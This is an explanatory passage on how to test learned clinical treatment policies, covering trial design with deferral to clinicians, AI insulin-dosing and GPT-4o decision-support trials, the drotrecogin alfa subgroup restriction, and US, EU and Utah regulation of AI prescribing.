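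### The dilution problem

A combined policy that defers in most states changes the treatment of only some patients. In a trial of all patients, those whose treatment is the same in both groups dilute its effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between mortality rates p₁ and p₂ in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

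This gives about 855 patients per group for the fall in mortality from 30% to 24% in state B of the invented hospital. Across all patients, the combined policy reduces mortality from 20.0% to 18.2%. Detecting that reduction takes about 7,500 patients per group, nearly nine times as many, although the 18 lives saved per 1,000 patients are the same ones saved in state B.

The formula for the number of patients needed divides by the square of the difference in mortality. State B contains 30% of patients, so the overall difference is 30% of the difference in state B, which by itself multiplies the number needed by about 11. Mortality is lower among all patients than in state B, so outcomes vary less and the multiple falls to nine.

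Restricting the trial to state B would therefore reduce the admissions needed from 15,000 to 5,700. Researchers can get the same gain by enrolling everyone and analysing state B separately, as long as they plan this in advance and use each patient's state at the time of randomisation. If they used a later state, the policy might already have affected which patients were in state B.

### Randomising where policy and clinician disagree

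Even in state B, clinicians will sometimes choose the policy's treatment without being told to. Suppose they do so for half of the 300 patients, whose mortality is 24% either way. The 18 lives saved must then all come from the other 150, whose mortality falls from 36% to 24%. Randomising only those patients makes the trial smaller again:

| Patients randomised | Mortality, standard care and policy | Number in each group | Admissions needed |
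|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20.0% and 18.2% | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| State B | 30% and 24% | 855 | 5,700 |
| State B, where policy and clinician disagree | 36% and 24% | 225 | 3,000 |

In such a trial, clinicians would have to record their intended treatment before seeing the policy's recommendation. If the two differed, a computer would randomly assign the patient to one or the other. When treatment involves repeated decisions, the simplest design randomises a patient at the first disagreement in a certified state and keeps the assignment for the rest of the stay. Deaths would then reflect all the treatment that followed.

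This design also directly tests for hidden confounding. In the mottled-skin example, a policy of giving everyone fluid alone was given a false certificate. The policy and the clinicians would disagree about the 4,100 patients to whom clinicians wanted to give a vasopressor. If these patients were randomised, mortality would be 36.3% with fluid alone and 30.4% with the clinicians' choice. About 1,000 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting this harm, which would lead to the certificate being withdrawn.

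The difficulty is persuading clinicians to take part, because the trial may ask them to give a patient in shock a different treatment from the one they have just chosen. If they exclude the disagreements they feel most strongly about, the trial will cover only patients whose treatment they were unsure about, as ARISE FLUIDS did, and a hospital should not apply the result to other patients. Recording an intended treatment every hour is also extra work, and clinicians might change what they write down because they know that a disagreement leads to randomisation.

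### Superiority in certified states and non-inferiority overall

A trial restricted to disagreements cannot detect effects of the policy on other patients. Deferral may still affect their care, because alerts could distract clinicians, or clinicians could take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is doing well. Suppose the combined policy saves its 18 lives in state B, but mortality rises from 10% to 12% in state A and from 50% to 56% in state C. Those increases add 18 deaths, so the policy saves no lives overall.

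A trial can guard against this by enrolling everyone and requiring both superiority in the certified states and non-inferiority overall. With 5,700 patients in total, the invented hospital's trial would have an 80% chance of showing superiority in state B. If deferral is neutral, it would have about a 77% chance of ruling out a one-point increase in overall mortality. If the harm in states A and C cancelled out the benefit, the policy would pass the overall test only about 15% of the time.

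The overall non-inferiority test needs fewer patients than a test of overall superiority because the policy is expected to do some good. The trial has to distinguish a true gain of 1.8 points from a loss of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 2.8-point gap, it needs about 3,100 patients in each group. If the policy made no difference to mortality, the same margin would require about 25,000 in each group. A hospital that expects no benefit and wants strong reassurance may therefore have no feasible way to get it from a trial. The EMA says researchers in this position should say so instead of choosing a margin because they can achieve it.

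A trial that requires both results needs no correction for multiple testing, because one lucky result is not enough to pass. But requiring both makes a good policy more likely to fail. In the trial of 5,700 patients, the chance of passing both tests would be about 68%. If the developers want to claim a benefit in each of several certified states, they do need a correction and an even larger trial. They could instead test all certified states together, but a large benefit in one could then hide harm in another.

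## Randomised trials of learned treatment policies

Several randomised trials have compared an algorithm's treatment decisions with those of clinicians, most often for insulin doses. Insulin lowers blood glucose. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels and nerves over years, while too much can lower it enough to cause a coma within hours. The right dose differs between patients and changes from day to day, so clinicians must keep adjusting it.

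### Insulin doses on hospital wards

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in Shanghai. For five days, 75 received insulin doses recommended by a computer system called iNCDSS, and 74 received doses set by senior physicians.

Endocrinologists first chose each patient's type of insulin and starting dose. Every day after that, iNCDSS used the patient's record to recommend doses for the next 24 hours. Physicians reviewed the recommendations on the morning round and adopted 752 of 760 (98.9%). The three physicians who set doses for the other group were a strong comparator, since each had more than ten years' experience in endocrinology, and all three were co-authors of the paper.

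The main outcome was time in range, the share of time that a patient's glucose was between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L. A sensor measured this, and its readings did not influence treatment. Time in range averaged 76.4% with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the physicians, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The non-inferiority margin was six percentage points, or about 86 minutes a day, so iNCDSS was non-inferior, but the trial did not show that it was superior. No patient in either group had a glucose reading below 2.2 mmol/L.

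Patients varied more than Ying and colleagues had expected, which made the interval so wide that iNCDSS would have failed the test if its average had been even one point below the physicians'. Ying and colleagues cite earlier studies for the margin but don't explain why patients should accept a loss of six points. The trial had no group treated by less experienced doctors, who could pass the same test if senior expertise adds less than six points over five days on a ward with standard meals.

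The trial excluded pregnant women and patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections, acute complications of diabetes or planned surgery. Every participant was on a specialist ward and had come into hospital to get their glucose under control. The result therefore doesn't apply to a patient with sepsis whose glucose is high because of the infection.

### Copying physicians or learning from outcomes

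The developers of iNCDSS fitted it to physicians' insulin doses rather than patients' outcomes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, used 38,406 doses from the records of 3,275 inpatients. On test data, the model's doses differed from the recorded ones by an average of 6.9%. According to the trial's *Study protocol*, the system was meant to mimic how senior endocrinologists adjust insulin.

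iNCDSS is an estimate of the behaviour policy, and a good estimate should do about as well as the physicians it copies. The trial is evidence that software can reproduce expert dosing, which could help hospitals with few endocrinologists. It does not test the more ambitious claim made for the AI Clinician, that a policy can learn from records how to do better than clinicians.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that claim in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. Using records of 12,981 inpatients, they trained one model to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to insulin. They then trained a second model to choose doses for patients simulated by the first, rewarding good glucose control. They also trained the second model to imitate clinicians, which kept its doses within a reasonable range.

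Wang and colleagues tested this system in a five-day clinical trial with 16 patients and no control group. Physicians adopted 90.2% of its recommendations, and average daily glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. This fall is not evidence that reinforcement learning improves on ordinary care, because patients admitted for high glucose would probably improve under any competent treatment. Chen and colleagues had seen a larger fall, from 11.3 to 7.9, when they tried iNCDSS on 23 patients without a control group, but iNCDSS was not significantly better than physicians in the later randomised trial.

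Wang and colleagues compared their system with physicians on past cases, using doses agreed by an expert panel as the reference. The system's average error was 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.27 for physicians with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for more senior ones. In a separate blinded comparison, experts preferred the system's plan to the treating physician's in 64.2% of cases. Both results measure agreement with experts rather than benefit to patients.

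The study also found that glucose control was best in patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern in sepsis for a policy that chose doses at random, so the pattern is weak evidence for the learned policy here too.

### Insulin advice outside hospital

*Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri, Battelino and colleagues, 2020) reports a six-month non-inferiority trial in 108 insulin pump users aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes. Every three weeks, half had their insulin doses adjusted with guidance from an automated program called DreaMed Advisor, and the other half with guidance from physicians.

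The NextDREAM Consortium (2020) ran the trial and reported that time in range was statistically similar in the two groups. The review *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* adds that fewer severe adverse events occurred with the program, but notes that its developers have not fully disclosed the algorithm. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, classes an earlier system from Nimri's team as rule-based. That system used fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "glucose is high" can be partly true. DreaMed Advisor's success may therefore be due more to rules written by experts than to learning from data.

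More trials of insulin-dosing algorithms have followed. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven randomised trials published between 2020 and 2025 and found no consistent advantage over expert decisions or established diabetes technology. Several of the trials were very small, including one with six participants.

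The largest benefit in the review came from a system that had not learned its doses from data. Nayak and colleagues gave adults with type 2 diabetes a voice assistant that asked for their morning glucose and adjusted their insulin using rules approved by clinicians. Over eight weeks, 81.3% of patients using the assistant reached their glucose goal, compared with 25.0% under usual clinic care. The assistant changed the dose an average of 7.3 times and clinicians 1.6 times, and the more frequent adjustments probably explain the better result.

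A system that adapts to each patient can also fail to help. Unsworth and colleagues tested a calculator that adjusted its mealtime doses using each user's past results. Rodrigues and colleagues report that it did no better than an ordinary calculator. Users accepted 78.7% of its recommendations, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and this lower acceptance may have hidden a benefit.

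The review leaves out the Nimri trial and a more encouraging one, *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*. In that 12-week trial, 84 adults with type 1 diabetes used either an app that recommended new doses every week or a calculator that did not adapt. The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. HbA1c fell by 0.40 percentage points more with the app (interval 0.05 to 0.75). This is evidence that the app is superior to the calculator, but the trial did not compare it with a clinician.

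The ISRCTN clinical trial register lists a trial closer in design to the one in Shanghai. An algorithm suggests mealtime insulin doses, which a physician can override, and certified endocrinologists set the doses for the control group.

### Therapists' time for chronic pain

Learned policies might also help when there are too few staff to give everyone the full treatment. Cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic low back pain usually takes ten weekly one-hour sessions. According to the trial protocol *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, only half of patients in the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system have access to a trained therapist, yet some patients improve after the first few sessions.

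Piette and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to adjust the type and length of therapy sessions to each patient's progress, tracked through daily step counts and other feedback. According to Neuroscience News, they aimed to show that this was non-inferior to standard telephone therapy and saved therapists' time. Among 278 patients, improvement in pain-related disability was non-inferior, and therapists spent less than half as much time. Under the EMA's draft guideline, a policy meant to save time would need both results.

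The system used feedback from patients in treatment, so it did not have to rely on confounded records. But the standard treatment was ten sessions regardless of how well a patient was doing. The trial did not test a simple rule that shortened treatment for anyone who was improving, which might have saved as much time.

### Decision support in intensive care

Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and the rest tested other computerised decision support. Eight of the ten improved some aspect of care, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse or how closely they followed a protocol. Most had no consistent effect on patients' outcomes.

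Two trials reported lower mortality, one testing a model for predicting sepsis and the other an early-warning system based on machine learning. Such systems identify patients at risk and leave the choice of treatment to clinicians, so these results provide little support for a policy that sets doses of fluid or vasopressor. Munoz and colleagues also found that reports often didn't state which version of an algorithm the researchers used or how clinicians worked with it. Without those details, another hospital can't be sure it is adopting what the trial tested.

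### A language model in Kenyan clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested advice covering almost all of primary care at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma in medicine handle most consultations. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the electronic record with advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and 51 to use the same record without the advice.

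The model reviewed what the officer had entered and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious any problem seemed. Officers could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. The trial excluded people who needed emergency care, had come for a routine check or vaccination, or could not give consent because of impaired mental capacity.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the model's advice and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08).

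The adjustment reverses the direction of the result. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one, 585 of 675 patients were in the control group, and at another, 1,088 of 1,489 were in the group with the model. Adjusting for such differences is reasonable, but the apparent benefit depends more on the statistical model than it would in a trial with balanced groups.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit is still possible. They had not set a non-inferiority margin, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety, particularly for rare harms.

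As in intensive care, the model improved measures of care more clearly than outcomes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to judge the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the model (odds ratio 1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34). They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The effect might have been larger if officers had followed the advice more often, but they would also have followed more of the unsafe advice.

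Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time, and better models than GPT-4o are now available. A newer model might give better advice, but researchers would still need a very large trial to show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Why insulin is easier than septic shock

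A physician who gives too much insulin in the morning can see the effect in that day's glucose readings and lower the next dose. Sugar usually corrects a low reading in the meantime. Errors can still be dangerous, but physicians can see and reverse most of them before they do lasting damage.

Blood pressure in septic shock also responds within minutes, but it is a less reliable guide because, as Komorowski and colleagues noted, some treatments improve it but worsen survival. Survival matters more, but it is a single outcome that follows dozens of decisions, so it is hard to tell which ones affected it. Two litres of fluid is also harder to reverse than a vasopressor infusion, which clinicians can turn down.

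Time in range is a substitute for outcomes that matter more to patients, such as eye and kidney damage, and five days of good readings are weak evidence about those. But trials that measure it can be much smaller. With the variation that Ying and colleagues observed, a trial would need about 120 patients per group for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a six-point margin, if the two treatments were equally good. A trial measuring mortality, with a death rate of 30% and a three-point margin, would need about 3,700 per group. A point of time in range matters far less than a point of mortality, however, so the smaller trial would answer a less important question.

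Insulin records are also probably less confounded than septic shock records. A physician adjusting insulin on a diabetes ward relies heavily on glucose readings and previous doses, which are in the record. Meals also matter, but Wang and colleagues point out that the patients in their data ate a uniform hospital diet. In septic shock, clinicians are more likely to act on unrecorded signs, such as mottled skin.

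These differences make the insulin trials weak evidence for a sepsis policy. But the trials do suggest that learned policies could be useful sooner in treatments that need frequent adjustment, have a measurable target and allow mistakes to be corrected quickly.

### Deferral and separate patient states

None of these trials appears to have certified a policy separately in each patient state or tested one that deferred where evidence was weak. In the Shanghai trial, physicians could reject a dose, but they had to recognise a bad recommendation themselves.

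The closest thing to deferral was a safety rule in the same trial. If a patient's glucose rose above 20.0 mmol/L or fell below 3.0, two independent chief physicians would review the system's recommendation. If they disagreed with it, the patient would leave the study and physicians would take over. This rule could limit further harm, but it applied only after glucose had crossed one of these limits.

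In the Kenyan trial, a green signal meant that the model had found no problem, so it was not deferral either. The model chose each colour by how serious an error seemed, without estimating whether similar patients did better when officers followed its advice.

A trial's entry criteria can serve as a crude form of deferral. A hospital could follow a simple combined policy by using iNCDSS only for patients who would have qualified for the trial and leaving the rest to physicians. However, the trial's overall result would not rule out harm in one group of those patients.

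Ying and colleagues compared results by type of insulin treatment. Time in range was almost identical for patients on premixed insulin (74.7% with iNCDSS and 74.5% with physicians). It was 78.6% against 65.0% for those on long-acting insulin alone, but even that difference was not significant. These comparisons were too small to certify the system for any one treatment. The Kenyan researchers also found no clear differences between subgroups, but they were unlikely to detect any with only 196 treatment failures in total.

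A larger insulin trial could properly test the system on each of the three types of insulin treatment that the Shanghai patients received. To have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority for each type, with the same six-point margin, the trial would need about 720 patients in all, roughly five times as many as Ying and colleagues enrolled. The system could then make recommendations for the types that passed and defer on the others. A network of hospitals could run such a trial in far less time than an equivalent one for septic shock.

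## Limiting a treatment to the patients in whom benefit was shown

Drug regulators sometimes approve a treatment only for the patients in whom a trial found a benefit. They did this with drotrecogin alfa (activated), a sepsis drug that Eli Lilly sold as Xigris. It is a manufactured form of activated protein C, a blood protein that limits clotting and inflammation. The restriction kept the drug from patients it did not help, but a later trial also found no benefit in the kind of patients it was approved for.

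### The trials of drotrecogin alfa

Bernard, Vincent and colleagues (2001) reported PROWESS, the trial behind the approval, in *Efficacy and Safety of Recombinant Human Activated Protein C for Severe Sepsis*. They gave 1,690 adults with severe sepsis, meaning sepsis with at least one failing organ, a four-day infusion of the drug or a placebo. In the drug group, 24.7% had died by day 28, compared with 30.8% in the placebo group, a relative reduction of 19.4% (95% interval 6.6% to 30.5%). Serious bleeding affected 3.5% of patients on the drug and 2.0% on placebo.

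The researchers had planned to enrol 2,280 patients but stopped early because the benefit at an interim analysis passed a preset limit. Trials that stop this way tend to overestimate the benefit, since they are most likely to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is. In a trial of another sepsis drug, tifacogin, mortality among the first 722 patients was 29.1% with the drug and 38.9% with placebo. That trial continued, and after 1,754 patients the rates were 34.2% with the drug and 33.9% with placebo.

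The FDA looked at how the benefit in PROWESS varied with the APACHE II score, which measures severity of illness from vital signs, laboratory results, age and chronic disease. The drug's 2008 US label, Eli Lilly's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, gives these deaths by day 28:

| APACHE II score | Died, drotrecogin alfa | Died, placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 24 | 82 of 436 (19%) | 83 of 437 (19%) | 0.99 (0.75 to 1.30) |
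| 25 to 53 | 128 of 414 (31%) | 176 of 403 (44%) | 0.71 (0.59 to 0.85) |

The agency approved the drug in November 2001 for adults with severe sepsis and a high risk of death. The label gave a score of 25 or more as an example of high risk. European regulators, using the same trial, instead required at least two failing organs. A patient with a score of 27 and one failing organ therefore qualified in the United States but not in Europe.

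The FDA also asked for a trial, called ADDRESS, in lower-risk adults. *Drotrecogin alfa (activated) should not be used in patients with severe sepsis* (Gupta, Milbrandt and Chelluri, 2006) summarises its results. The researchers planned for 11,444 patients but stopped after 2,640 because the trial was unlikely to show a benefit. By day 28, 18.5% of patients on the drug and 17.0% on placebo had died. Serious bleeding affected 3.9% of patients on the drug and 2.2% on placebo.

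ADDRESS also included 324 patients with scores of 25 or more, for example because they had only one failing organ. In this group, 29.5% died on the drug and 24.7% on placebo, the opposite of the PROWESS result. But the patients on the drug were older and more often had several failing organs than those on placebo. Gupta and colleagues therefore drew no firm conclusion, and still described the benefit in high-risk patients as well documented.

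European regulators were less confident. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Xigris (drotrecogin alfa (activated)) to be withdrawn due to lack of efficacy* (2011), they approved the drug on condition of a yearly review. In 2007, they concluded that later studies had not reproduced the PROWESS result and asked Lilly for a new placebo-controlled trial.

That trial was PROWESS-SHOCK, in 1,697 adults with septic shock who still needed vasopressors after receiving fluid. Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues reported in *Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (2012) that 26.4% of patients on the drug and 24.2% on placebo had died by day 28 (relative risk 1.09, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.28). Lilly withdrew the drug worldwide in October 2011.

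PROWESS-SHOCK also tested the American restriction directly, because 832 of the patients analysed had scores of 25 or more. By day 90, 42.6% of them had died on the drug and 42.3% on placebo. The corresponding figures in PROWESS were 41% and 52%. The confidence interval for the difference in PROWESS-SHOCK runs from about six percentage points of benefit to seven of harm, which excludes the 11-point benefit seen in PROWESS.

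Lilly suggested that advances in sepsis care might have contributed to the result (Eli Lilly's *Lilly Announces Withdrawal of Xigris® Following Recent Clinical Trial Results*). This is possible, but patients with high scores still had a high risk of death in PROWESS-SHOCK, and the drug did not help them.

### What the restriction achieved and what it missed

The restriction protected lower-risk patients. In ADDRESS, the drug caused about 17 extra serious bleeds per 1,000 of these patients without reducing deaths, so the FDA was right not to rely on the average result of PROWESS.

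But excluding patients who don't seem to benefit does not strengthen the evidence that the others do. If the drug had no effect in anyone, the apparent benefit was due to chance, and dividing the patients by severity made the group with the larger share of it look especially promising. A developer who searches records for the states where a learned policy looks best also risks mistaking chance for benefit.

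Most of the studies that followed approval did not test whether the drug worked in high-risk adults. The FDA requested trials in lower-risk adults and in children, and both stopped early without showing a benefit. Another trial enrolled 1,935 high-risk adults, but it gave the drug to all of them and tested whether they should also get heparin, so it could not show whether the drug worked. PROWESS-SHOCK began enrolling in 2008, more than six years after the US approval.

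Such delays occur partly because doctors may be unwilling to give a placebo once regulators have approved a drug as life-saving. PROWESS-SHOCK recruited hospitals that did not regularly use drotrecogin alfa. With a learned policy, a hospital could avoid this problem by randomising a few patients in the certified states from the start, since deferring to standard care in all other states would not reveal a false certificate.

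### How to judge a claim about a subgroup

The first check on a subgroup claim is an interaction test, which was inconclusive for vasopressin in VASST. In PROWESS, comparing the two halves in the table gives a p-value of about 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 20. The FDA's clinical review divided the patients into four groups by severity and found a p-value of 0.09. Both results are weak support for a rule that decides who gets a drug.

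Bernard and colleagues had reported a consistent effect across subgroups, but they checked only whether each subgroup's interval included the overall relative risk of 0.81. Both intervals in the table include it, but the interval for the less severely ill patients also includes 1. The data were therefore compatible both with the same relative benefit for everyone and with no benefit in half of the patients.

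The number of subgroups the researchers examined also matters. They specified the severity groups in advance, which is better than choosing them after seeing the results, but the trial had about 25 such analyses. With 25 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 72%. The trial's subgroups overlapped, so this figure is only a rough guide.

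Other ways of dividing the patients looked at least as convincing. Halfway through PROWESS, Lilly changed the eligibility rules and the manufacturing process. Mortality was 28% on the drug and 30% on placebo among the 720 patients enrolled before the new rules, and 22% and 31% among the 970 enrolled afterwards. The test for an interaction between treatment and enrolment period gave a p-value of 0.08, so by that measure the period predicted benefit about as well as the severity score did. The FDA's reviewers investigated both changes but could not explain the difference.

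The result for chronic illness was even stronger, with a p-value of 0.01. Among patients with severe chronic disease, 28% died on the drug and 47% on placebo, compared with 24% and 27% among the rest. Regulators could have restricted the drug on the basis of that finding too, and PROWESS alone could not have shown which restriction was right.

A biological reason makes a subgroup claim more credible, especially if researchers predict the direction of the difference before the trial. It was never clear why activated protein C should work only above a certain severity score. Replication is the strongest check, and PROWESS-SHOCK did not replicate the claimed benefit.

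### Smaller benefits and reversed benefits

A treatment can benefit every group of patients but help some more than others. Suppose a drug reduces everyone's relative risk of death by 19%. The risk would fall by about nine percentage points for a patient who starts at 49%, the placebo death rate in the most severely ill quarter of PROWESS, and by about two points for a patient who starts at 12%, the rate in the least ill quarter. If the drug also raises the risk of serious bleeding by 1.5 points in both groups, a regulator might reasonably restrict it to sicker patients even though the relative effect on deaths is the same.

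In a reversal, the treatment helps one group and harms another, as the learned policy did in states B and C of the invented hospital. Researchers need convincing evidence of both the benefit and the harm to establish a reversal.

In PROWESS, the drug seemed to harm the least ill patients rather than help them. Among the least ill quarter of patients enrolled under the original rules, 23% died on the drug and 10% on placebo, a relative risk of 2.36 (interval 1.14 to 4.87). Under the amended rules, 10% of the least ill quarter died on the drug and 14% on placebo. The FDA's reviewers said that chance might explain the harm but that lower-risk patients needed further study. ADDRESS then found no clear effect on deaths.

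Leaving the decision to clinicians saves lives where a policy would do harm, but it gives up some benefit where the policy would still help, only less. In the second case, a hospital should defer to clinicians only if the evidence of benefit is too weak or the policy's drawbacks outweigh the gain.

### A restriction that held up, and enrichment designs

Cetuximab, a drug for advanced bowel cancer, blocks a receptor that signals tumour cells to grow. A gene called KRAS passes the signal on inside the cell. Some mutations leave KRAS switched on permanently, so blocking the receptor should make little difference in tumours that have them.

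*K-ras Mutations and Benefit from Cetuximab in Advanced Colorectal Cancer* (Karapetis et al., 2008) used stored tumour samples from a randomised trial to test whether the drug's benefit depended on K-ras mutation status. Among patients whose tumours had no mutation, median survival was 9.5 months with cetuximab and 4.8 months with supportive care alone. Among those with a mutation, it was 4.5 and 4.6 months, respectively. The p-value for the interaction was 0.01. The comparison was not in the trial's original plan, but there was a biological reason to expect the result, and other trials of drugs with the same target found it too. The FDA changed the labels of these drugs in 2009.

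The restriction turned out to prevent harm as well as wasted treatment. In a later trial of a similar drug, panitumumab, patients with KRAS mutations who received it with chemotherapy went a median of 7.3 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 8.8 months for those who received chemotherapy alone.

Researchers can also use a patient characteristic to decide who enters a trial, which is called enrichment. The FDA's 2019 guidance describes two main kinds. Prognostic enrichment selects patients likely to have the outcome, such as death. Predictive enrichment selects patients likely to respond to the treatment.

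Prognostic enrichment makes a trial smaller even if the treatment works equally well in everyone. To detect a 20% relative reduction in deaths with 80% probability, a trial needs about 3,200 patients per group if 10% would otherwise die, but only about 560 if 40% would. The APACHE II score was a good prognostic marker in PROWESS. The American restriction also relied on it as a predictive marker, for which there was much less evidence.

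Predictive enrichment can show that a treatment benefits the selected patients, but not whether it would benefit others. The main trial of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, enrolled only women whose tumours had high levels of HER2, the protein the drug targets. A later trial tested the drug in 3,270 women with lower levels. After five years, 89.8% of those who received it and 89.2% of those who did not were alive without invasive cancer, which supported limiting the drug to women with high levels.

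To test a learned policy, researchers could first randomise patients in all the states where it makes recommendations. At an interim analysis, they could stop enrolling patients in states where the policy seemed to do no good and continue in the others. They would have to plan this in advance and correct for it in the final analysis.

### Intended use and planned changes to software

Medical software has an intended-use statement, which specifies what the software does, who should use it and, like a drug's approval, which patients it is for. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised a version of DreaMed Advisor to help health professionals adjust insulin pump settings for people with type 1 diabetes. A statement for OVISS might cover adults with septic shock who already receive norepinephrine, but that would still include many patient states in which nobody had shown that the rule was better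 than clinicians.

US law exempts certain software that recommends treatment to health professionals from FDA authorisation, if they can review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions would not qualify, because clinicians have too little time for such a review. A policy for septic shock would therefore probably not be exempt.

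In January 2026, the FDA relaxed a different part of that guidance. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This change would make little difference to the AI Clinician, because it chooses among 25 treatments and guidelines often allow several.

Updating a learned model can also require a new application to the FDA. Since a 2022 change in US law, a company can instead ask the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA guidance reissued in August 2025, the plan describes each intended change, how the company will make and test it, and its likely benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as the software stays within its intended use.

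Retraining a sepsis policy on newer records could fit within such a plan, but extending it to children would normally require a new application. How well this protects patients depends on whether the plan's tests guard against biocreep and hidden confounding.

In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions falls into the highest risk class of medical device if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must then assess it. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for such devices, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It also lets developers make changes without a new assessment if they specified those changes in the original one. The act as passed applied these requirements to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028.

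### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived legal requirements that would have prevented the pilot, and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

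*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a system that can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug. The system can renew it for another 30, 60 or 90 days, but cannot start a new drug or change the treatment.

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. Medical Economics (2026) also lists ADHD drugs, drugs that need regular laboratory tests, and pain medications as excluded. But according to Healthesystems, some drugs on the contract's list treat pain, so the exclusion probably covers only some painkillers.

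Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a system that renews prescriptions for patients in Utah. Patients confirm that they are in the state and send a selfie and photo ID. A chatbot then asks about symptoms, other drugs and changes in medical history, and the system checks the patient's prescription record and screens for allergies and drug interactions. If it finds a problem or is uncertain, it hands the case to a physician. Patients whose prescriptions it won't renew can get a free video consultation.

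This is deferral, but Utah set the boundary differently from a certified policy. It chose drugs and tasks that seemed low-risk, without first showing that patients using those drugs do at least as well when software handles the renewal. According to Axios, Doctronic's data showed that its recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, but agreement with doctors does not measure how patients fared afterwards.

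Human review is supposed to decrease in stages. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can prescribe alone. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. Even if the first 250 included no unsafe renewals, the true rate of unsafe renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%. That rate might be acceptable for errors that cause little harm, but not for dangerous ones.

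The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between the system and its supervising clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the system, though the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

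In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years.

The board's concern is reasonable, but the system should be compared with how carefully clinicians now reassess patients at renewal, and with what happens to patients who run out of medicine while waiting. A trial could randomise eligible patients to the system or to ordinary renewal and measure missed doses, emergency visits and overdue changes in treatment. Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that Intermountain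 and University of Utah Health have signed on.

### Use beyond the approved group

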